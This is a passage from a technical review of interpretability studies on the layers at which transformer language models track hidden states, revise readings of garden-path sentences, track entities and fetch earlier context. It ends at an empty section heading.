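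They explain this by which information is needed to predict the next symbol. The second bit of a group is random regardless of the first, so the model has to keep the first bit for later, but the last layer can drop it without harming the current prediction. In Mess3, by contrast, different beliefs lead to different predictions, so the belief has to last until the output. Joining the layers also gives the regression more inputs, which may account for some of the improvement. Even so, the last layer has little use for a smoothed estimate, which need not affect the next symbol at all, so a study that probed only that layer could easily miss it.

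### How one layer can combine the evidence

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer causal model tracks Mess3. Exact filtering goes through the symbols in order, with each update depending on the last. Attention reads all the earlier positions at once, so the model has to do something else. It starts from the probabilities that hold before any evidence and adds a separate correction for each symbol:

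$$P(S_t)+\sum_{i\le t}\big[P(S_t\mid o_i)-P(S_t)\big]$$

In the two-state example, a single letter shifts the probability of the state that emitted it by 0.3 from the starting value of 0.5. The shift is multiplied by 0.8 for each letter of distance. At the third letter of a, b, b, the sum for state A is 0.5 + 0.192 − 0.24 − 0.3 = 0.152, close to the exact value of 0.160. For b, b, b, the sum is −0.23, which cannot be a probability, while the exact value is 0.05. A further step has to turn such sums into proper beliefs.

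Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labor in their trained models. After the attention step, the vectors formed the pattern that the sums predict for a middle range of Mess3 settings, and matched it less exactly outside that range. After the feed-forward step, they formed the pattern of the exact beliefs. Attention weights also fell with distance at the rate the theory predicts. When the settings made the corrections alternate in sign, a model with one attention head did worse because attention weights cannot be negative, but adding a second head solved the problem.

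An encoder could treat later symbols the same way, adding their contributions in the same attention step and layer that handle earlier symbols in filtering. For the first state in a, b, b, the sum would be 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.24 − 0.192 = 0.37, a rough version of the smoothed value of 0.44. Piotrowski and colleagues trained only causal models, so whether encoders do this remains to be tested. But the calculation gives no reason to expect evidence from later symbols to arrive in a higher layer.

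### Readable early, used later

Two studies from 2026 looked for belief states in ordinary pretrained language models, which have to work out the rules of an unfamiliar HMM from the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters from each of 40 HMMs. They trained linear probes on the last 5,000 positions, by which point the models' predictions had stopped improving.

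The probes could recover the belief states from the early to middle layers onward. At the best layer, they accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the true beliefs, depending on the model and the HMM. For some HMMs, they also recovered more of the belief than the correct next-letter probabilities would reveal. But part of the score comes from something simpler than belief tracking. Probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before it, so information about the latest letters can account for much of the score.

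Balcells and colleagues then changed the beliefs represented at the last ten positions. The model's predictions moved toward those that the new belief implies, and the change worked best in the final third of the layers. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. To make these changes, they fitted a regression from beliefs to vectors, the reverse of an ordinary probe. This should avoid the fault that Emneby and colleagues identified, in which a probe relies on nearly constant directions that the model does not use.

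In another test, they changed the beliefs at 5,000 positions and checked whether later layers contained the matching predictions for the next letter. Later layers generally did when the change was made about a third of the way up or higher. When it was made lower down, the original prediction tended to return in later layers. This pattern did not hold in the Gemma models.

Dai and colleagues found a sharper gap between where the belief can be decoded and where it is used in the 28-layer Qwen-3-1.7B. They chose one HMM that changes state slowly and emits noisy symbols, so a good estimate has to combine many observations. They could already decode the belief well with the probe in layers 0 to 2. But when they replaced the entire vector at the current position in those layers with one from a sequence that implied a different belief, the prediction did not shift to match the new belief. The same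 replacement worked in higher layers.

Later layers probably overwrote the replacement, as in the shape-counting model that Huang and Chang studied, here by gathering the evidence again from the earlier positions. Dai and colleagues did not find the same gap in an HMM whose latest symbol nearly identifies the state, which leaves much less evidence to gather. They also found that in OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read the belief, but replacing the vector did not have the intended effect at any layer.

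How early the belief seems to appear also depends on the size of the probe. For another HMM, a probe restricted to the nine main directions of variation in Qwen's vectors read the belief well in layers 0 to 3 and 20 to 26, but less well in between. A probe given 243 directions read it almost perfectly from layer 1 onward. The information was therefore still present in the middle layers, but less prominent.

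These results concern the current state, but a causal model might also smooth its estimates of earlier states if doing so helped it learn an unfamiliar HMM. Baum-Welch, the classic method for learning an HMM's probabilities from its output, alternates between smoothing the hidden states and using the smoothed estimates to improve the probabilities. A language model that learned this way would have to revise its estimates of earlier states as it processed the sequence. Dai and colleagues compared the predictions of 12 language models with those of Baum-Welch and other methods on 75 HMMs. They ruled out Baum-Welch because it predicted well after only a few symbols, while the language models improved gradually. The best match inside Qwen was a simpler method that predicts from a short window of recent symbols and involves no smoothing.

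### More distant symbols peak in higher layers

Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, trained a 16-layer transformer on sequences from a mixture of hidden Markov models. At each layer, they tested how well they could use the vector at one position to identify the symbols 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 positions earlier.

Nearer symbols were easier to identify overall. For every distance, accuracy rose and then fell through the layers, peaking in a higher layer for symbols further back. Hao and colleagues conclude that the model uses nearby symbols first and gradually includes more distant ones in later layers. They also found that the hidden state became readable in an earlier layer than the identity of the HMM that had generated the sequence. This makes sense if recent symbols are enough to suggest the state but telling one HMM from another takes a longer run of symbols.

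These peaks show only where a symbol is easiest to read, but their order matches the distance effect that Brunner and colleagues found in BERT. In both cases the delay comes with distance alone. Hao and colleagues tested only earlier symbols, whose identity was never in doubt, so the model had nothing to revise.

This complicates any test of smoothing in a causal model. The belief-state studies by Shai, Piotrowski, Balcells, Dai and their colleagues did not attempt one; they all compared the model's vectors with beliefs about the current state. To test smoothing, researchers could use an HMM in which some later symbol depends directly on the first state, so that keeping an up-to-date estimate of that state helps the model predict. They could then compare sequences in which the first symbol identifies the first state with sequences in which only the latest symbol does. The first state would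 be equally far back in both, so distance could not explain the result if the estimate became readable and usable in a clearly higher layer when the evidence came late.

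## Where do causal models revise their reading of earlier words?

A causal model never recomputes an earlier word's vectors, so it has to store any correction to its reading of that word at later positions. The old reading stays in the context along with the new one, and experiments show that the model often still uses the old one when it processes later text. None of the studies of misleading sentences measured the layer at which a corrected reading first forms, but the most closely related measurements mostly point to the lower and middle layers.

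### What the model has before "ran"

A causal model computes the same vectors for "the deer", at every layer, in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", even though "the deer" is the object of "hunted" only in the second sentence. In the first, the model can represent the deer as the subject of "ran" only at "ran" or in "into the woods".

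What the model stored at "the deer" may not commit it firmly to the wrong reading. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) examines sentences cut off just before the word or punctuation mark that settles their structure, such as "After the politician signed the bill". The bill is the thing signed if a comma follows, but the subject of a new clause if "was" follows. Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's vectors as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These are usually easier to interpret than the raw numbers.

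In Pythia-70m, a small six-layer model, many lower-layer features detected single words. Features for grammatical roles, such as subjects and objects, appeared in the upper half of the layers. When the researchers switched the subject features on and the object features off, and adjusted the features marking the end of a clause, the model's usual preference for the comma reversed. Changing random features had no effect. Without any intervention, features for both readings were active in the same sentence. A probe for the grammatical link between verb and noun also gave both readings some probability in every layer.

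If the same holds for "the deer", then at "ran" the model only has to give more weight to an analysis it already has rather than build a new one, which could take very few layers. However, this evidence comes from a tiny model, and the features account for its behavior imperfectly. On a scale where 1 means the selected features reproduce the full model's preference, they scored 3.48 on sentences like the one about the politician and 0.20 on the other type that Hanna and Mueller analyzed.

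### What surprise at "ran" can tell us

In an early study, *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2*, Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff (2022) compared GPT-2's hidden states for misleading sentences with those for versions made clear by a comma or an extra word such as "that". In their examples, the gap between the two widened at the word just before the verb that reveals the misreading. They attribute this to different expectations about the next word, so it is not a sign that the model revised its earlier reading.

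The surprise itself is also hard to interpret. People slow down at words like "ran" far more than a standard language model's probabilities predict. One possible reason is that models keep more readings open than people do. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tested this by limiting how many parses could be kept by models that build parse trees as they go. With fewer parses, the predicted slowdown grew but stayed orders of magnitude below the human one, even when the researchers removed every parse that fitted the correct reading. The paper concludes that people probably do something more, such as reanalyzing the sentence.

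*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) complicates that conclusion by showing that neural language models fine-tuned on misleading sentences could account for the human slowdown through word probabilities alone. The size of the surprise at "ran" is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has revised its reading. A better test is how the sentence affects the text that follows.

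### What the sentence leaves behind

Ding ran this test on 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. The method comes from experiments on people, who tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered. The model first processes the deer sentence and then the start of an unrelated one, "While the nurse washed the baby". Ding measured how strongly the model prefers to treat the baby as the object of "washed":

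$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

The missing comma in the first sentence, or the verb "hunted", might affect $L$ even if the model never misread anything. Ding therefore compared four versions of that sentence:

| | Without a comma | With a comma |
|---|---|---|
| Verb that can take an object | While the man hunted the deer ran… | While the man hunted, the deer ran… |
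| Verb that cannot | While the man slept the deer ran… | While the man slept, the deer ran… |

The *residue* of the abandoned reading is the difference between the two verbs without a comma, minus the same difference with a comma:

$$A = \big(L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}\big)_{\text{no comma}} - \big(L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}\big)_{\text{comma}}$$

This isolates the effect that occurs only when the comma is missing and the verb can take an object, the combination that leads to the misreading.

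Across the 22 models in the main experiment, the residue averaged 0.72 nats (units of natural logarithm), which means the abandoned reading roughly doubled the odds of treating the next noun as an object. The residue was 76% as large as the effect of "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the deer really is the object. It was positive in all 22 models and clearly above zero in all except Pythia-160M, one of the smallest. On another 48 sets of sentences that Ding held back until the analysis was fixed, the median was lower, at 0.36 nats, but the residue was again positive in every model.

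A model might also become more likely to omit commas without ever taking "the deer" as an object. To test this, Ding replaced "the deer" with "they", which cannot be the object of "hunted". The contrast between the two was still 0.47 nats, about two thirds of the original residue, so most of the effect depends on having a noun that could be an object. The string "hunted the deer" might also be enough on its own. In "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", the grammar rules out the object reading, and the residue fell to a median of 12% of its usual size. But it was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B, so part of the effect may come from the string itself in some of the stronger models.

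The corrected reading also leaves a trace. Ding measured how surprising "cried" is in "While the nurse washed the baby cried", which contains the same ambiguity. The more surprised the model had been when the first sentence ruled out the misreading, the more it shifted toward the corrected structure in the second. On this measure the two traces nearly cancel out, with an average net effect of only 0.05 nats. A researcher using this measure alone could have concluded that the misreading had disappeared.

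### Where later text finds the old reading

To locate the two traces, Ding used activation patching in nine models. Ding replaced the vectors for "the deer" with those from the version with the comma, where the deer is the subject from the start, and recomputed the rest of the sentence. The nurse sentence then attended to the new vectors either at "the deer" or at "ran into the woods", and to the original vectors everywhere else. The table shows the fraction of the residue that remained.

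| Model | New vectors at "the deer" | New vectors at "ran into the woods" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 1.89 |
| All nine, pooled | 0.37 | 1.01 |

In every model, "the deer" carried more of the residue than the words after it, and in the two largest models it carried almost all of the residue. When processing the later text, the models therefore drew mainly on vectors computed before the correction, although more recent vectors with the corrected reading were available. Values well above 1 in the last column make sense if "ran into the woods" carries the corrected reading, since removing it also removes what counteracted the old reading.

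Ding also checked that the replacement removed the old analysis and did not simply disturb the model. For this test, Ding substituted vectors for "the deer" that came from a different context but were still computed with the deer as the object. This left 70% to 111% of the residue in place.

In three models, Ding replaced the vectors at "the deer" only from a certain depth upward. These are the study's most useful results by layer:

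| Layers replaced | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Upper three quarters | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Upper half | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| Upper quarter | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

In Llama and Mistral, replacing the upper half left the whole residue in place, so later text must pick up the old reading in the lower half of the stack. In Qwen, later text picks it up partly in the third quarter, but not in the top quarter. These results show the depth at which the *old* reading has its effect. Finding the depth of the correction would require the same layer-by-layer replacement at "ran into the woods", which Ding did not report.

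### Corrections and follow-up questions

A statement can similarly keep influencing a model's answer after an explicit correction. Ding gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the retracted statement still shifted the answer toward Thursday, by 0.6 to 2.3 nats more than when the text mentioned Thursday as the day of a dinner instead.

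However, the wrong day often reached the answer by a different route. In six models, blocking the answer's attention to the first statement made no difference, but blocking all later positions from attending to it removed the pull. The wrong day had passed through the words in between, possibly including the correction itself. In the other three, including Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the pull came directly from the first statement. An outdated fact can therefore persist even at positions after the correction.

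To find out which reading the model settled on, Hanna and Mueller asked it questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" and looked for two strategies. The model could *repair* its reading by reusing the subject and object features from the original sentence, for instance by ignoring some of them, or it could *reanalyze* the sentence by setting those features aside and building new ones.

They found neither. The larger model they tested, Gemma-2-2b, answered 71% to 83% of the questions correctly, depending on the sentence type. But the features behind its answers had almost no overlap with those behind its original reading (0.2% at most), and the most important ones pushed the answer toward "yes" or "no" regardless of grammar. Ding likewise found that the sentences that produced wrong answers most often were not the ones that left the largest residue. Whether a model answers correctly is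 therefore weak evidence of whether it revised its reading of the sentence's grammar.

### When Greek word order becomes readable

*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) examines every layer of three Greek-tuned models. In Greek, case endings mark who did what, and the words can come in different orders. The study gave the models pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of a noun and a verb inside a relative clause. In English, a pair would be "the man that the woman saw left" and "the man that saw the woman left", with a case ending in both to show that the woman saw the man. The study used a probe to tell the two orders apart.

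The probe performed at chance in every layer on the words up to and including "that". The causal mask guarantees this, because the two sentences are identical up to that point. On the words that follow, the probe beat chance from the early layers onward, did best in the middle layers, and fell back toward chance in the last ones. All three models showed this pattern. Once the deciding words appear, the information therefore becomes readable in the early layers, at the positions where the mask first allows it.

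The study is less informative about revision, since neither order leads the model into a mistake it must correct. The probe also received only four numbers per layer, which summarize how the vector values are distributed over a whole stretch of words, so it can't show which word held the information.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues' main claim, however, is that the late layers recode word order toward the usual form. They base this on a probe trained on layers 20 to 31 of a 32-layer model. On the early layers, the probe ranked sentences worse than chance and labeled 99.3% of those with the less common order as having the usual one. The 99.3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe also gave that label to 98.0% of the sentences that did have the usual order. If the code had simply flipped, the probe should have mislabeled most of those too. The worse-than-chance ranking, together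 with probe weights that change sign around layer 22, is better evidence that the format changes. Even so, word order was readable much earlier, and putting it in a new format is different from revising it.

### Does each update need a higher layer?

"Ran" calls for one revision, but a story may change the same fact many times. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that this pushes results up the stack. Suppose that a model keeps track of a situation $s$ and updates it with each new input $x$:

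$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

If computing $s_t$ requires the finished result $s_{t-1}$, each update has to happen in a higher layer than the previous one, as in the grid-walking task of Fan and colleagues.

This is the closest that any of these works comes to a general argument for late revision in causal models. It depends on the updates happening one at a time, though, and Mozer and colleagues note an exception. Sometimes a model can combine many updates into a single function of the starting situation and all the inputs:

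$$s_t = g(s_0, x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models, mostly the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, to give the order of three or five objects after up to 100 rearrangements. Probing and patching suggested that the models combine neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements covered, as in the hopping task of Sanford and colleagues, so 100 rearrangements would take seven layers. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then computed the rest by combining pairs. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models update the order one rearrangement at a time.

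These models compose updates through their layers, and longer histories need more depth. But the required depth grows slowly, and the researchers had trained the models on this one task.

### Objects in boxes

Pretrained models that read ordinary sentences seem to work differently. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what is in the boxes, describes some changes (such as putting a watch into Box 1 or moving an apple from Box 0 to Box 1), and ends with "Box 1 contains the". These changes update the earlier description rather than correct a misreading of it, but they raise the same question because they change what the model should conclude from earlier text.

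Tang and colleagues trained probes on the final word, "the", at every layer of CodeLlama-13B. They tested two pairs of competing hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | What probes should find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model updates all boxes as the text goes along | The location of every object | Accuracy below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12) |
| It gathers information only about the box in question, once the question names it | The contents of that box | Accuracy near 0.9 (chance is about 0.5) |
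| At the last word, it applies the changes one after another through the layers | Earlier contents of the box in lower layers than the final contents | Not found |
| It applies the changes in parallel | Earlier contents less readable, and around the same layers as the final ones | Found |

The accuracies count only objects that the text mentions, since a probe could otherwise score well by predicting that almost every object was absent. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar overall. Probes at the words describing each change also did poorly at identifying what was in the box at that point, so the model did not seem to keep a running record there either.

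CodeLlama did poorly on the full task. With no example answers in the prompt, it named the exact contents of a non-empty box in 13% of texts with one relevant change and 29% of those with two. Tang and colleagues therefore limited the comparison of earlier and final contents to texts that the model completed correctly.

The results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues. Tang and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the texts do. A sentence about putting a watch into Box 1 names both the object and the box, so the model can collect the relevant mentions at the end without working through the history. An instruction to move whatever is in first place to fourth place names no object, so its effect depends on everything before it.

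The conflict may be smaller than it appears. In the pairwise method, the last position after a few layers holds the combined effect of the most recent changes rather than an earlier state of the boxes. A search for earlier states in lower layers at the last word would miss this combined effect. Tang and colleagues have good evidence against one-at-a-time updating at that word, but their layer comparison alone cannot rule out other ways of combining changes. The poor results at the words describing each change make a running record of any kind less likely.

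When the text says a jar was removed from Box 2, CodeLlama attaches something like a "removed" tag to the word "jar" in the sentence about the removal. Tang and colleagues could read the tag best around layers 5 to 10 of 40, and erasing it in an early layer made the model include the jar in its answer again. As with the deer, the first mention stays as it was and the change is stored at a later position, in this case in a low layer.

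The tag marks the object without regard to the box. If a hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, the contents of the boxes should not change, but CodeLlama removed the hat from Box 3 in 84% of such texts, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%.

### Applying a change only when a question needs it

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave four Gemma and Llama models texts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the boxes then swap contents. A model could store the new pairs, "Box R, sock" and "Box S, rabbit", right after the swap, or it could keep the original pairs and look up Box S when asked about Box R.

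The evidence favors the second option. In patching experiments, information about the sock moved directly from its original mention to the answer in the later layers, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence and the question. Changing the vector at the end of the prompt affected the answer more than changing the one at the end of the swap sentence, as we would expect if the model completes the swap only when it answers.

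In Gemma-2-9B, Oh and Demberg traced the process to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads, which were enough on their own for 89% accuracy. They then replaced the attention pattern of one group of these heads with the pattern from a text whose question required the object at the other position. This strongly raised the score of the rabbit, which was at that position in the original text, so these heads seem to determine which position the model attends to.

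The last example comes closest to a revision with a measured depth. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies stories in which Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. If neither can see the other, Bob doesn't know what Carla's container holds. If a later sentence states that Bob could observe Carla, the reader should conclude instead that he knows it holds coffee.

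Prakash and colleagues found a repeated pattern in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, that they call a *lookback*. The model places a label next to information it may need, such as the word "beer", and a copy of the label at a later position. Attention matches the two labels and brings the information to the later position. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favors this because the model can't predict which question will come. Labeling the facts takes less computation than working out every possible answer.

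Patching put the steps at these depths:

| Step | Layers | Share of the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the order of characters and objects sit at their own words | 20–34 | 25–43% |
| Copies of these labels sit at the words for the drinks | 33–38 | 41–48% |
| The question picks up the fact that Bob could see Carla | 24–31 | 30–39% |
| The last position knows which drink to fetch, but does not yet have it | 34–52 | 43–65% |
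| The last position fetches the drink | 52–56 | 65–70% |

The third row shows the change in what Bob knows, which takes place below the middle of the stack. The next two steps retrieve the answer. These figures come from 80 simple two-character stories per test, all of which the model had answered correctly, so harder revisions might well take more layers.

### Position matters more than depth

An analysis of a revision in a causal model should first identify the word at which it happens. The "removed" tag appears at the word for the removed object, the swap takes full effect only at the question, and the corrected role of the deer can't appear before "ran". Because of the causal mask, the change has to be held at later positions, but not necessarily in a high layer.

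A study that looks only at the last word can easily conclude that the revision happens in later layers than it does. In the story about Bob and Carla, the model has applied the deciding fact by layer 31, but the answer first appears at the last position after layer 52, or 65% of the way up. The extra depth comes from fetching the drink, which the model would have to do even if nothing had changed.

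A late correction would also be of limited use. Ding found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picks up the deer's old role in the lower half of its 32 layers. If the right role first formed at "ran" in layer 24, it would come too late to compete with the old one in those lower layers.

The old reading may therefore persist either because the model corrects the role in a layer too late for later words to use the correction, or because it corrects the role early but still attends to "the deer". Comparing the layers at "ran" with and without the comma could show which explanation is right.

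## At what depth do causal models fetch and combine earlier information?

Causal models seem to fetch most of the information they use from earlier text in their lower and middle layers. The upper layers mainly refine the prediction at the current position, although some fetching continues well into the upper half for arithmetic and for questions that chain two facts. The experiments that show this don't involve revised readings, but they provide a baseline for judging whether a revision comes late. If ordinary fetching continues until 60% of the way up the stack, a revision at that depth is no later than other uses of earlier text.

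### Skipping layers at earlier positions

Csordás and colleagues asked whether language models build on earlier results as they go up the stack, with later steps of a computation in later layers. In the most informative of their tests, they ran a prompt through Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and recorded what each layer added to the residual stream. They then picked a random position and ran the prompt again, skipping one layer at every position up to that point. Later positions still used all their layers, so any change there must have come through attention to the altered vectors. The size of the change in a higher layer $l$ is

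$$\frac{\lVert c^{\,l}-\bar{c}^{\,l}\rVert}{\lVert c^{\,l}\rVert}$$

where $c^{\,l}$ is what layer $l$ normally adds at a later position and $\bar{c}^{\,l}$ is what it adds after the skip.

Skipping a layer in the lower half could change later positions a great deal, while skipping one in the upper half barely affected them, except for a few layers at the very top. But when the researchers skipped a layer at every position, the upper layers affected the model's predictions about as much as the lower ones did. The upper layers compute something that matters for the next token but has little effect on later positions.

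These results come from only 10 grade-school math problems. Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over all positions and prompts, so even occasional use of the upper layers should have shown up. But skipping one layer at a time can miss work that several layers share. In BERT, for example, Lasri and colleagues found that blocking attention in any single layer made almost no difference, while blocking it in several layers did make a difference.

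The skipping test shows only that little of what later positions read from earlier ones was written in the upper half of the layers, not which layers read it. The residual stream preserves much of what lower layers add, so layer 70 at a later position could still read something that layer 20 wrote at an earlier one.

The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 gave similar results, but Qwen 3 32B did not. Qwen's lower layers made little use of results from earlier positions. The model began to combine information across positions at around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer brought over most of that information. So a large model can do much of its fetching in the upper half of its layers, though the other models in the study did not.

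### The same test on protein models

In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) applied the skipping test to causal and bidirectional transformers trained on proteins. These models process a protein as a sequence of amino acids, much as a language model processes text. For the bidirectional models, the researchers hid 15% of the tokens, skipped a layer at a random subset of positions, and measured the effect at hidden positions where the layer was not skipped.

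In the causal models, much as in Llama, skipping early layers had large effects and skipping late layers had small ones. In the bidirectional models, skipping layers near either end of the stack had weak effects, so positions influenced each other mostly through the middle layers. An encoder can use the whole sequence from layer 1, but these models apparently make limited use of that ability in some early layers.

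In ESM3, a bidirectional model that can also take a protein's three-dimensional structure as input, effects were weakest in the early layers and strongest in the middle and later ones. Through the first 60% of the layers, the model's vectors for a protein's sequence were very similar to those for its structure. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common format, which delays the main computation.

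Most of these measurements used 40 proteins, and the model families differ in training data as well as in which positions they can use. The altered positions also lay on both sides of the measured ones, so the test cannot show whether information from later in the sequence arrives in higher layers. It does show that the depth at which a model performs a step can depend on what else it has to do first. This could explain a late result in an encoder even if the result has nothing to do with later text.

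### How long a model needs its earlier tokens

Csordás and colleagues used *residual erasure* to find out when a model stops using a token. They replaced the token's vector at one layer with the average vector for that layer and measured how much the answer changed. On an arithmetic problem in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle layer and hardly mattered after that. If the model had worked through the problem one step per layer, the numbers for the later steps should have mattered for more layers. The pattern was less clear for a question that chained two facts, but erasing tokens in the upper half of the layers again had little effect.

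These are individual examples, and erasing one token leaves intact any copies of its information at other positions. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) had already disturbed all earlier positions at once in four 32-layer models. In the *noise* condition, they replaced these positions' vectors at one layer with random ones or shuffled their numbers. In the *freeze* condition, they stopped updating the earlier positions after a given layer, so all higher layers read that layer's vectors.

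The table shows the layer from which the model did about as well as it did undisturbed.

| Task and model | Freeze | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Naming capitals, three models | About 15 | About 20–25 |
| Adding and subtracting single digits, Llemma-7B | 16 | Only in the top 10% of layers |
| Answering from a paragraph, Llama2-7B | About 20 | 25–27 |
| Answering from a paragraph, Yi-6B | 25 | Never fully |
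| Answering from a paragraph, Mistral-7B | 30 | Never fully |

Arithmetic shows why both conditions are useful. Llemma could still do it when the earlier tokens were not processed past the middle of the stack, but it needed access to their vectors almost to the top. Its upper layers were apparently still fetching the numbers, using representations that the lower half had already finished computing. This fits the skipping test, in which later positions made little use of what the upper layers wrote at earlier ones.

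This finding fits less well with the erasure result, where the numbers stopped mattering halfway through the layers. The two experiments used different models and methods. Random vectors are unlike anything a model normally reads, so they may disrupt the model even when it no longer needs the original information. Noise therefore probably overstates how late the fetching continues, while erasing one token at a time probably understates it.

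Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also asked for the capital of Italy and copied in the vector for "France" from another prompt. Doing this in roughly the lower two thirds of the layers changed the answer from Rome to Paris, while doing it in the top third had no effect. When they instead removed attention from the upper layers, the models often still named capitals correctly, but Llemma's arithmetic fell to chance wherever the removal began. This result may overstate Llemma's need to fetch numbers, because removing attention also removes the processing it does on a position's own vector.

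They concluded that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it internally. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four finer stages: combining nearby tokens into words and names, building features of meaning, turning these into candidate predictions, and sharpening the result. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, deleting a middle layer or swapping it with its neighbor left most predictions unchanged, but deleting the first layer severely damaged them.

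The early layers in these models attended mostly to nearby tokens, and attention became less local in higher layers. This suggests that distant context enters later, but Csordás and colleagues point out that upper layers might instead spread their attention over a wider range of tokens. Lad and colleagues also trained probes to tell whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, and the probes did best in the middle layers.

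### Do harder problems use higher layers?

If each step of a problem waits for the previous one, problems with more steps should use higher layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a *depth score*:

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is how much skipping layer $l$ at earlier positions affects the higher layers at later positions, on average. If only layers 10 and 30 had an effect, with sizes 3 and 1, the score would be (10 × 3 + 30 × 1) / (3 + 1) = 15. The score would be higher for harder problems if the model relied more on its upper layers for them.

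The researchers used 20 examples from each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems. They also used examples from MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that require chaining facts together, with 20 for each number of facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

This is weaker evidence against late steps than it appears. The score counts only effects on later positions, so it would miss a model chaining several facts in the upper layers of the position that is about to produce the answer. The difficulty levels in MATH are also only a rough guide to how many steps depend on one another.

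*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Qwen2.5 models. One of its measures locates the layer where the model switches from removing material from the residual stream to strengthening what is already there. In a 28-layer model, this was layer 17 for questions about everyday situations, layer 20 for grade-school math and layer 18 for contest math. Versions trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more of their layers.

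Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable. For one small reasoning model, a measure based on the logit lens gave depths of 20, 1 and 24 on the same three tasks.

In a more controlled study, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found some effect of difficulty. They gave models short family stories that end in a statement such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". The model has to combine between 2 and 10 relationships to supply the next word, "grandson". They changed one relationship in the story, then copied in vectors from the original story one at a time to see which would restore the original answer. If copying the vector at the changed word restores the answer at a given layer, the model has not yet passed on all the important information from that word. If copying the vector at the last word restores it, the information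 has reached the last word.

In longer stories, information tended to leave the changed word in lower layers. It also began to reach the last word in lower layers in stories that originally contained only brothers and sisters, but not in stories with more varied relationships. Pretrained models therefore seem to use more layers for longer chains mainly by starting in lower layers, the opposite of what the late-layer expectation suggests. The patching tests used at most 30 stories per setting, including stories the model got wrong.

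In several of the larger models, a logit lens showed correct answers emerging a few layers later for longer stories. Curth and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed such differences because they averaged over many answer tokens and defined difficulty loosely.

Fine-tuning on the task changed the pattern, so that GPT-2 and Pythia models started combining relationships earlier and finished later as the stories got longer. They brought the story's last relationship into the answer first and its first relationship last, most clearly when the researchers had updated all the weights. Those fully fine-tuned models added the first relationship in the highest layers, but they had lost their general language ability.

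Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, whereas fine-tuning a Llama model on arithmetic had little effect. They examined only a few examples by hand. Together, these results suggest that how a model spreads work over its layers depends partly on what it had to learn, and that general pretraining only weakly pushes models to reserve upper layers for hard problems.

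There is also a theoretical reason for useful depth to vary by task. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, studied simplified transformers that infer a hidden rule from examples in the prompt. One layer works as well as many when the possible rules follow a single bell curve, but extra layers help when the rules form a tree of groups and subgroups, because each layer can narrow down the group and use the result to select what to read next.

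### When the second lookup comes too late

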